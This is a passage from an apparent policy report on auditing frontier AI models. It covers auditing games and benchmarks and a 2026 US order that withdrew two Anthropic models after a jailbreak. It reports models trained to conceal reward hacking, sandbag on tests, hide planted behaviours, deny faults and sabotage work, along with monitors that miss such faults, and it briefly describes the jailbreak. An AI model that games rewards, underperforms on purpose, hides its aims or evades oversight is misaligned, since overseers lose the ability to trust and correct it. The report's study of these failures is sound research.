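| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the model, without copying the weights | Search for failures systematically, study the internals, fine-tune the model |
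| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, and keep a copy |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the company's own test results | Trace a fault to its origin and choose better tests |

A health ministry that wants a chatbot to stop giving wrong painkiller doses can use black-box access to show that a dose is wrong. But its testers can't examine the model separately from any filters the developer has put around it, so they don't know whether the model or the filters need fixing. With grey-box access, they might discover that the chatbot gives the right dose a probability of only 51% and the wrong one 49%, which they couldn't learn by asking a single question.

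White-box access lets testers calculate how a small change to a question would change the model's answer, so they can search for failures without guessing at wordings. They need this because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token questions. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities the model doesn't normally show. But if the model gave a wrong dose because it had learned from an outdated leaflet, the testers would want to search the training data to find the leaflet.

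De facto white-box access seems the most useful level for a regulator, because the developer keeps the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through a restricted interface or in a secure room, under a contract that punishes leaks. A developer that fears theft can therefore allow deep inspection. A government that wants to keep running the model after a dispute with the developer would need its own copy of the weights.

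*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that it works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also considers the results guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That claim now looks too strong, given the research Rost cites on models that recognise when they are being tested.

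Auditing practice has moved slowly since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on trust from the company. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The best audits of early 2026 reached only the first level, and the top two were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The paper also warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

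### A model with a concealed aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) proposed the "auditing game" to test auditors. A red team trains a model to have a particular problem, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In the paper's game, the problem was reward hacking, pursuing high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The red team also trained the model to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams of auditors discovered the reward hacking, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

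This is encouraging, because the auditors had to find something the model was concealing. But three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result might not hold for a model with a different aim. The game also included no harmless model, so it did not penalize auditors who suspect every model.

The number of winning teams doesn't separate the effect of access from that of skill either. With only four teams, one unusually good researcher could change the result. The players were research teams, so their success doesn't show what an ordinary regulator's staff would find. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

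Anthropic later replayed the game with AI agents as the auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that two kinds of tools were key to winning: interpretability tools, which help an auditor read the model's internal calculations, and a tool that searches the training data by meaning. Both require more than black-box access, which suggests that deep access mattered a lot for this model. However, Anthropic warns that a tool may help a person less than it helps an AI agent.

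### A government team tests itself

AISI ran a harder game with its own researchers as auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

The auditors received five models. The red team had trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to sandbag, or underperform, on some tests. The other three were harmless. Some models in both groups had odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the models' internals, but could not retrain the models. In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could also retrain them. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

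| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (wrongly accused) | 49% (cleared) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (wrongly accused) | 92% (wrongly accused) |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% (wrongly accused) | 95% (wrongly accused) |

After the first phase, the auditors were right about one of the five models, and they were confident that only Cedar was fit for release. After the second phase, they were right about two, while tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average.

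The same people examined the same models in both phases, so this comparison comes closer than the Anthropic game to isolating the effect of access. Permission to retrain the models let them catch Cedar and clear Maple. The comparison is still imperfect, because the auditors also had more time in the second phase and no longer judged Oak correctly.

The first phase shows that access alone doesn't produce understanding. One of the auditors' tools, a probe that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly pointed to Cedar, but the auditors reached the wrong conclusion because they didn't trust it enough. Their caution was reasonable, since the probe also raised false alarms about harmless models.

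The team also ran out of time. They never retrained the models on the test where Oak was hiding its ability, and they didn't retrain Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues think this retraining would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. Even with 240 hours and the weights of all five models, the team was short of reliable methods and working time. More chips would have helped only if they had made the retraining faster.

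In the game, retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct example from a test restored its full ability on that test, a very useful result for regulators. Retraining sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But an agency that wants to know how dangerous a model is can use retraining to measure its full ability without settling whether it had been hiding anything. The agency would need permission to retrain the model, and AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers don't always get it.

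The game was probably harder for the auditors than most real audits. The red team trained its models specifically to fool them, as a malicious developer might. A model that picked up the habit by accident could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods. One team and five models are too few to calculate a reliable detection rate.

### Fifty-six models and one auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can audit each model without remembering earlier answers. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

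The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, a more lenient standard than a court or a minister would apply. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor one extra tool at a time and ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
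|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Basic black-box tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same black-box tools, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| White-box "steering" of the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The black-box tools included writing the first words of the model's answer and making it continue text outside the chat format. An ordinary chat window allows neither, so even a regulator that wanted only these tools might have to ask the developer for them.

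White-box tools did less well than one would expect from Casper and colleagues. The best of them did worse than the best black-box tools. On the easiest models, the average success rate was 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with white-box tools. Steering models towards honesty was particularly unhelpful because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

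While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. AuditBench's results give that claim some support. But AuditBench didn't give the auditor a tool for searching the training data, which had been so useful in Anthropic's replay of the earlier game. The results therefore count against some white-box tools, at least when a small AI model uses them, but don't show how valuable outside-the-box access is.

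For governments, the most important comparison in AuditBench is between the second and third rows, where the auditor had the same access to the audited model. With the basic version of text completion, the auditor had to think of useful prompts itself, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. When a second model wrote the prompts, the success rate rose from about 35% to 58%. Some of this gain may come from the extra computation, but much of it presumably comes from using the same access well, as a skilled auditor would.

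The auditor also sometimes misinterpreted the evidence it found. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A white-box tool found signs of the format of competitive programming problems in the model's internal processing, which was a strong clue, but the auditor followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, transcripts described a model whose replies grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

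The right tool could make a large difference on a particular fault. Through chat alone, the auditor noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. A white-box tool raised this to eight, and two of the prompt-writing tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only praise to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this favouritism, but with one prompt-writing tool it did so in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. A regulator can't know in advance which fault it is looking for, so it needs several tools and somebody who knows when to switch between them.

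The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 extra tools lowered the success rate compared with chat, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type most resembles future frontier models, so none of these figures is a forecast of what a regulator would achieve.

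### Whether AI auditors can replace scarce staff

If AI agents could do most of an auditor's work, a government would need fewer of the experts it struggles to hire. The agents are cheap. The auditor wrote about 290 million tokens across all the AuditBench runs, which would cost around $2,900 at $10 per million tokens, without counting the audited models and the tools. A week of a good consultant's time could easily cost more.

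Anthropic's replay was less successful. Its investigator found the concealed aim in 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fix on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). So the agents probably made the same mistakes, or the system failed to recognise some right answers. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the result.

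Agents did better on narrower tasks. When a researcher specified a behaviour, one of Anthropic's agents built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

A human auditor made a large difference in a game from January 2026. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. Unlike the models in the earlier games, these had no training in hiding what they did. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the three saboteurs and two harmless models. Samuel Bowman, who also examines Anthropic's real models before release, then had two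 hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly. The tester's own reports and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

The tester's summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when the software combined them into an overall report. To take an invented example, if 2,080 conversations scored 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour and 20 scored 10, the average would be 2.08, too close to 2 for anyone to notice. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations instead.

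AISI's team faced models trained to hide their abilities, while Bowman's saboteurs sometimes announced their intentions, so the gap between the team's 240 hours and his two isn't evidence that companies have better auditors. Bowman's experiment does show how an expert and an AI agent can divide the work. The agent produced far more evidence than a person could in two hours, and the expert knew where to look in it.

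A regulator should therefore expect AI auditors to change its staff's work before they reduce the number of staff it needs. It could assign each expert more models and have agents repeat routine tests whenever a developer changes something. It would still need people to check the agents' conclusions and defend them to a company's lawyers. The AI auditors tested are all much weaker than the best models of December 2026, so success rates could rise quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help with their tools.

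In all three of these projects, an Anthropic model did the auditing and Anthropic's researchers helped design the game. That is fine for research, but an agency that audits Anthropic with Claude is not fully independent, because it relies on the company for both the auditor and the system being audited.

### Frontier models are becoming harder to oversee

Auditors are getting better tools while the models they examine become more capable. AISI's May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could deteriorate. It divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. All three depend on the model leaving evidence that somebody can read.

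AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers now commonly have one AI model watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The evidence comes from AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) adds that developers can't yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended, and that one recent failure happened during AISI's own testing. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers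 monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Suppose a law gives a regulator full access to a model, including its weights, its training records and every log of what it did. If the model does more of its work without writing down its reasoning, the regulator can learn less from those logs than it could a year earlier, even though its legal rights are the same.

A clean audit also becomes weaker evidence when auditors miss more faults. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault and auditors never flag a harmless model. If they find 58% of the faults, the success rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 4.5%. If they find 22%, the average for the hardest type of model, the chance falls only to 8%. The auditors in AISI's game wrongly flagged all three harmless models at first, so real auditors would also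 produce false alarms.

In that situation the regulator has to decide what to do about a model that nobody understands well enough. It could limit what the model may do without human approval, or delay its use in hospitals and power stations until the developer has better evidence. It could also require developers to preserve whatever makes their models easier to monitor. Each of these requires legal authority and someone with enough technical skill to recognize that an audit that finds no problems is only weak evidence of safety.

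### An experiment that would separate access from skill

Most of these experiments vary the auditor's tools or access. Few hold access fixed and vary the skill of human auditors, although a government needs that comparison to decide whether to hire engineers or demand more from developers. Part of the reason, according to Anthropic, is that human auditors vary in skill and recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible. Even fewer experiments study government staff. AISI's auditors were public employees, but they specialized in this kind of research, and the experiment had no less skilled group to compare them with. A real-world comparison of two reviewers who examined the same records in New York comes closer to what a government needs.

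A better experiment would recruit two groups from governments. One would be experienced inspectors from existing regulators, who know how to question a company but have never tested an AI model. The other would be technical staff like AISI's. The groups roughly follow Rost's distinction between people who can talk to specialists and people who can do the specialists' work. Half of each group would get black-box access, and the other half would also get the weights, the training data and permission to retrain the models.

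Each auditor would examine several models with different planted faults, and some with none, so that false accusations count against the auditor. AuditBench shows that researchers can produce many such models, but its faults are now public, so the organisers would have to plant new ones. Every auditor would get the same number of hours and computing budget.

The auditors should also have to write a repair order. An engineer who doesn't know the answer would carry it out, and the organisers would check whether the fault was gone and whether the model still worked. This would expose orders that a developer could satisfy by making a chatbot refuse every medical question.

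If skill is the bottleneck, the technical staff should do better than the inspectors at both levels of access, and the inspectors should gain little from seeing more. If access is the bottleneck, both groups should do badly when they can only ask questions and much better with the weights and data. If only the technical staff improve with the weights and data, a government that buys access without hiring anyone able to use it is wasting its money. The organisers could also give some inspectors an AI auditor and see whether they catch up with the technical staff.

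If skill raises success as much as the prompt-writing model did in AuditBench, from about 35% to 58%, the experiment would need about 150 audits to detect the effect by the usual statistical standards. Testing whether skill matters more when access is deeper would take about 600 audits, if the added effect is equally large. At 16 hours each, 150 audits would take 2,400 hours and cost $240,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is less than the cost of the API credits for the Hugging Face investigation.

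If each person did five audits, the smaller version would need 15 inspectors and 15 technical auditors for two weeks. It would probably need somewhat more people than that, because audits by the same person tend to have similar results. The inspectors should be easy to find, but many governments don't have 15 people who could serve as technical auditors.

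## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Auditing experiments assume that the developer cooperates, but in June 2026 Anthropic refused when US officials asked it to withdraw a newly released model. That evening the Commerce Department sent an order, and within five hours nobody in the world could use the model. The government did not own the servers, and its testing body seems to have had little influence on the decision.

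### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards with particular prompts. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called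 at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

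The order's text did not restrict Americans, but it covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, which it had no reliable way to check. Even a check that was right 99% of the time would misjudge a million people in every 100 million, and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions. It therefore switched both models off for everyone.

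On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order with a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach users the government wants to keep them from.

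### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

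Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods away from military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also covered people with no connection to those services, such as a Canadian accountant.

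Under export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Handing over model weights would probably count, but someone who uses Fable 5 receives only answers from Anthropic's servers, not the weights.

There is a good case that using a model remotely isn't an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, advised companies that remote use of cloud software falls outside the rules if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

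The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train its own, so access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a weakness in this argument. The rules on deemed exports do not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

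Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another legal justification. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, and the user certainly receives the answer. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but most people don't ask Fable 5 about hacking. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would need technical evidence that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

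Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge had little time to rule on the challenge.

### What made Anthropic comply

The events of 12 June come close to a controlled comparison. In the early afternoon, officials had Amazon's report and demanded that Anthropic take the models down, but it did not. That evening, with the same report, staff and computing power, they threatened prosecution, and Anthropic complied. The main change was the legal force of the demand, though Anthropic's executives had also learned during the day how determined the White House was, which may have contributed.

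Computing power played almost no part in the shutdown. Customers could reach Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the government addressed its order to Anthropic alone. If Anthropic had defied it, officials could have turned to the cloud companies, so compute gave them a fallback. No public account mentions any country that hosts data centres having a say in whether the models kept running. This is what one would expect if control comes from legal authority over the developer. It is weaker evidence about the bargaining power of host countries, because the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and none of them is known to have tried to bargain.

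The government could compel compliance even if its legal authority was uncertain, because a company that ignores an order it considers unlawful faces criminal charges if the court disagrees. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, without an order. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone but began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

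### The reported flaw

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much this would help an attacker. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

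In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them completed it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that served as the auditor in AuditBench. Anthropic also gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

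These results make Amazon's demonstration look ordinary. They don't quite prove that the technique was harmless, because Amazon may have tried it only on easy targets. A better test would be to try the technique on tasks that normally only Mythos 5 can do and count how many Fable 5 completes. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government has not published test results that contradict it.

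Amazon gave its report to the government, which gave Anthropic only a verbal account on 12 June. Anthropic then reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It had to repair the flaw but was not certain that it was looking at the right one.

No agreed scale existed for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score rather high on ease of use, if asking a model to fix some code is all it takes. Officials who cared most about ease of use could therefore have understood the report correctly and still been more alarmed than Anthropic.

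To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government therefore got a change to the model as well as a temporary halt. Anthropic worked with officials on the repair, but it built the classifier and alone published a figure for how well it works.

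### What CAISI tested

The government employs people who could have checked. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was CAISI's job.

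Little is publicly known about what CAISI did. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gave no dates, methods or results. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but didn't name the agency. Lutnick, as quoted by Fox Business, credited BIS with the evaluation behind the withdrawal. CAISI doesn't appear to have published anything about the safeguards itself, so its verdict is known only from Anthropic, the company it was testing. It is also unclear whether CAISI tried Amazon's technique or checked the 99% figure.

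If Anthropic's account is right, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the order, though they may have reached that view only afterwards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders shaped. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

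### CAISI's budget, legal basis and publications

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI this year. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so it has about $15 million to spend in 2026. A bill before Congress would authorise $20 million, the most that House budget rules currently allow, and a more ambitious draft proposes $100 million.

Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. BIS has $122 million for enforcement alone, about eight times CAISI's whole budget, and has asked Congress for $301 million. The Commerce Department therefore spends far more on enforcing export rules than on working out which AI models are dangerous.

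CAISI has skilled staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But no law sets out its duties, and neither AI companies nor other agencies have to listen to it. It tests American models under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three such agreements, with xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. In May the Commerce Department removed details of these agreements from its website without explanation.

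A body without a legal basis is also easy to interfere with. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Around the time of the Fable launch, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

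CAISI still assessed some models during the pause. On 17 July it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and that month it also assessed another, Kimi K3, with AISI. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a 2026 letter that these evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

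### Enough power, too little understanding

The June order clearly shows that legal authority can stop a closed model. The government didn't need chips, the model's weights or agreement about the facts.

Critics say the order was poorly targeted. The government wanted to keep a hacking tool from foreign adversaries, whom Anthropic says it was already blocking. The order also took Fable 5 from Americans and Mythos 5 from people using it to defend computer systems, including some in allied countries. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign employees could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further and claims that such a ban locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models. That is an exaggeration, because the paper relies on the share of technical staff born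 abroad, up to 70%, and the rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents wherever they were born.

A more precise order might have given Anthropic a week to block the reported technique, or restricted only Fable 5's work on software vulnerabilities. To write such an order, officials would have needed to know what the technique could do and whether a fix was feasible. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about these things in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Liccardo's office. They asked who did the technical evaluations, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

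Both interpretations are right, because they concern different kinds of control. Authority was enough to stop the model, but deciding whether to stop it and what to change required knowledge that the government either lacked or didn't use. CAISI's position makes it quite plausible that the government had the knowledge but didn't use it, in which case hiring more testers would not have helped unless somebody had to take their findings into account. The problem was found by Amazon's researchers rather than the government, and they found it by prompting the model, which takes skill but no access to its weights.

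### A voluntary framework with an order behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop secret tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

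The threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how many operations its training took, so developers can't avoid it by training more efficiently. But applying it requires someone to test models well. The order gives the NSA the leading role and doesn't mention CAISI, although it requires officials to consult the Commerce Department through CAISI's parent agency.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Conner (2026) nevertheless describes the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. He had argued this at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government forced one company to withdraw its models, then asked another to limit a launch, and on 8 July reportedly cleared OpenAI to release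 GPT-5.6 widely. A company that has seen this will want approval before it releases anything. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the political right.

The best evidence that the procedure is hardly voluntary comes from officials. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler, the head of export control, told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

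The administration can reply that it hasn't broken any promise. The disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used export law, which the disclaimer doesn't restrict. This reading is fair, but it means the disclaimer gives developers very little protection.

An ordinary licensing system would at least tell companies what they have to do. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. The unknowns Conner lists include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a restriction that would affect British and European testers. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it worries that secret rules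 would let a president favour friendly companies or demand changes to what models tell people.

In September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented them as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. The June order is still as much a precedent as it was before these two measures.

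### Models the order could not reach

On 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who date the release to 13 June, treat it and new models from Rio de Janeiro's city government and a Japanese laboratory as replies to the order. The order can't have prompted Z.ai to build the model, since training one takes far longer than four days. It may have affected the timing, and it certainly helped the marketing. The Japanese laboratory, for example, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

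NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2 would help users develop exploits, and anyone who runs it on their own machines can get round its safeguards. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, an order that withholds a closed model's hacking abilities gives defenders roughly that long to repair their systems. That time could be valuable, but only if defenders keep access to the best model in the meantime, and in June they lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

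In August, Z.ai chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The US government had no power over Z.ai comparable to its power over Anthropic. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

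### The Pentagon as a customer

The US government had already tried to influence Anthropic through its purchasing. Anthropic insisted on some safeguards on military use of Claude, and the Department of Defense objected. In February the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein calls that step legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems.

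As a customer, the Pentagon could find another supplier but couldn't get Claude on its own terms, even though it is one of the world's largest buyers of technology. Smaller governments that try to change a developer's conditions through procurement contracts will probably have less success.

The quarrel also makes the June order harder to interpret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously frightened by Fable 5 and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But Amazon had no obvious reason to harm a company it had invested in, and the government also held back GPT-5.6, whose developer was on better terms with the Pentagon. Spite alone doesn't explain the order, but it may explain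 why officials gave Anthropic so little time to respond.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Members of Congress have since introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and a Frontier Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to address some of these problems. The center's own proposal would allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A judge reviewing such an order will need independent evidence about the model, which CAISI could supply. On 25 June the House Science Committee passed a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's $20 million a year would let CAISI do slightly more of what it already does.

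## How Britain and the EU fared in getting access to Claude Mythos

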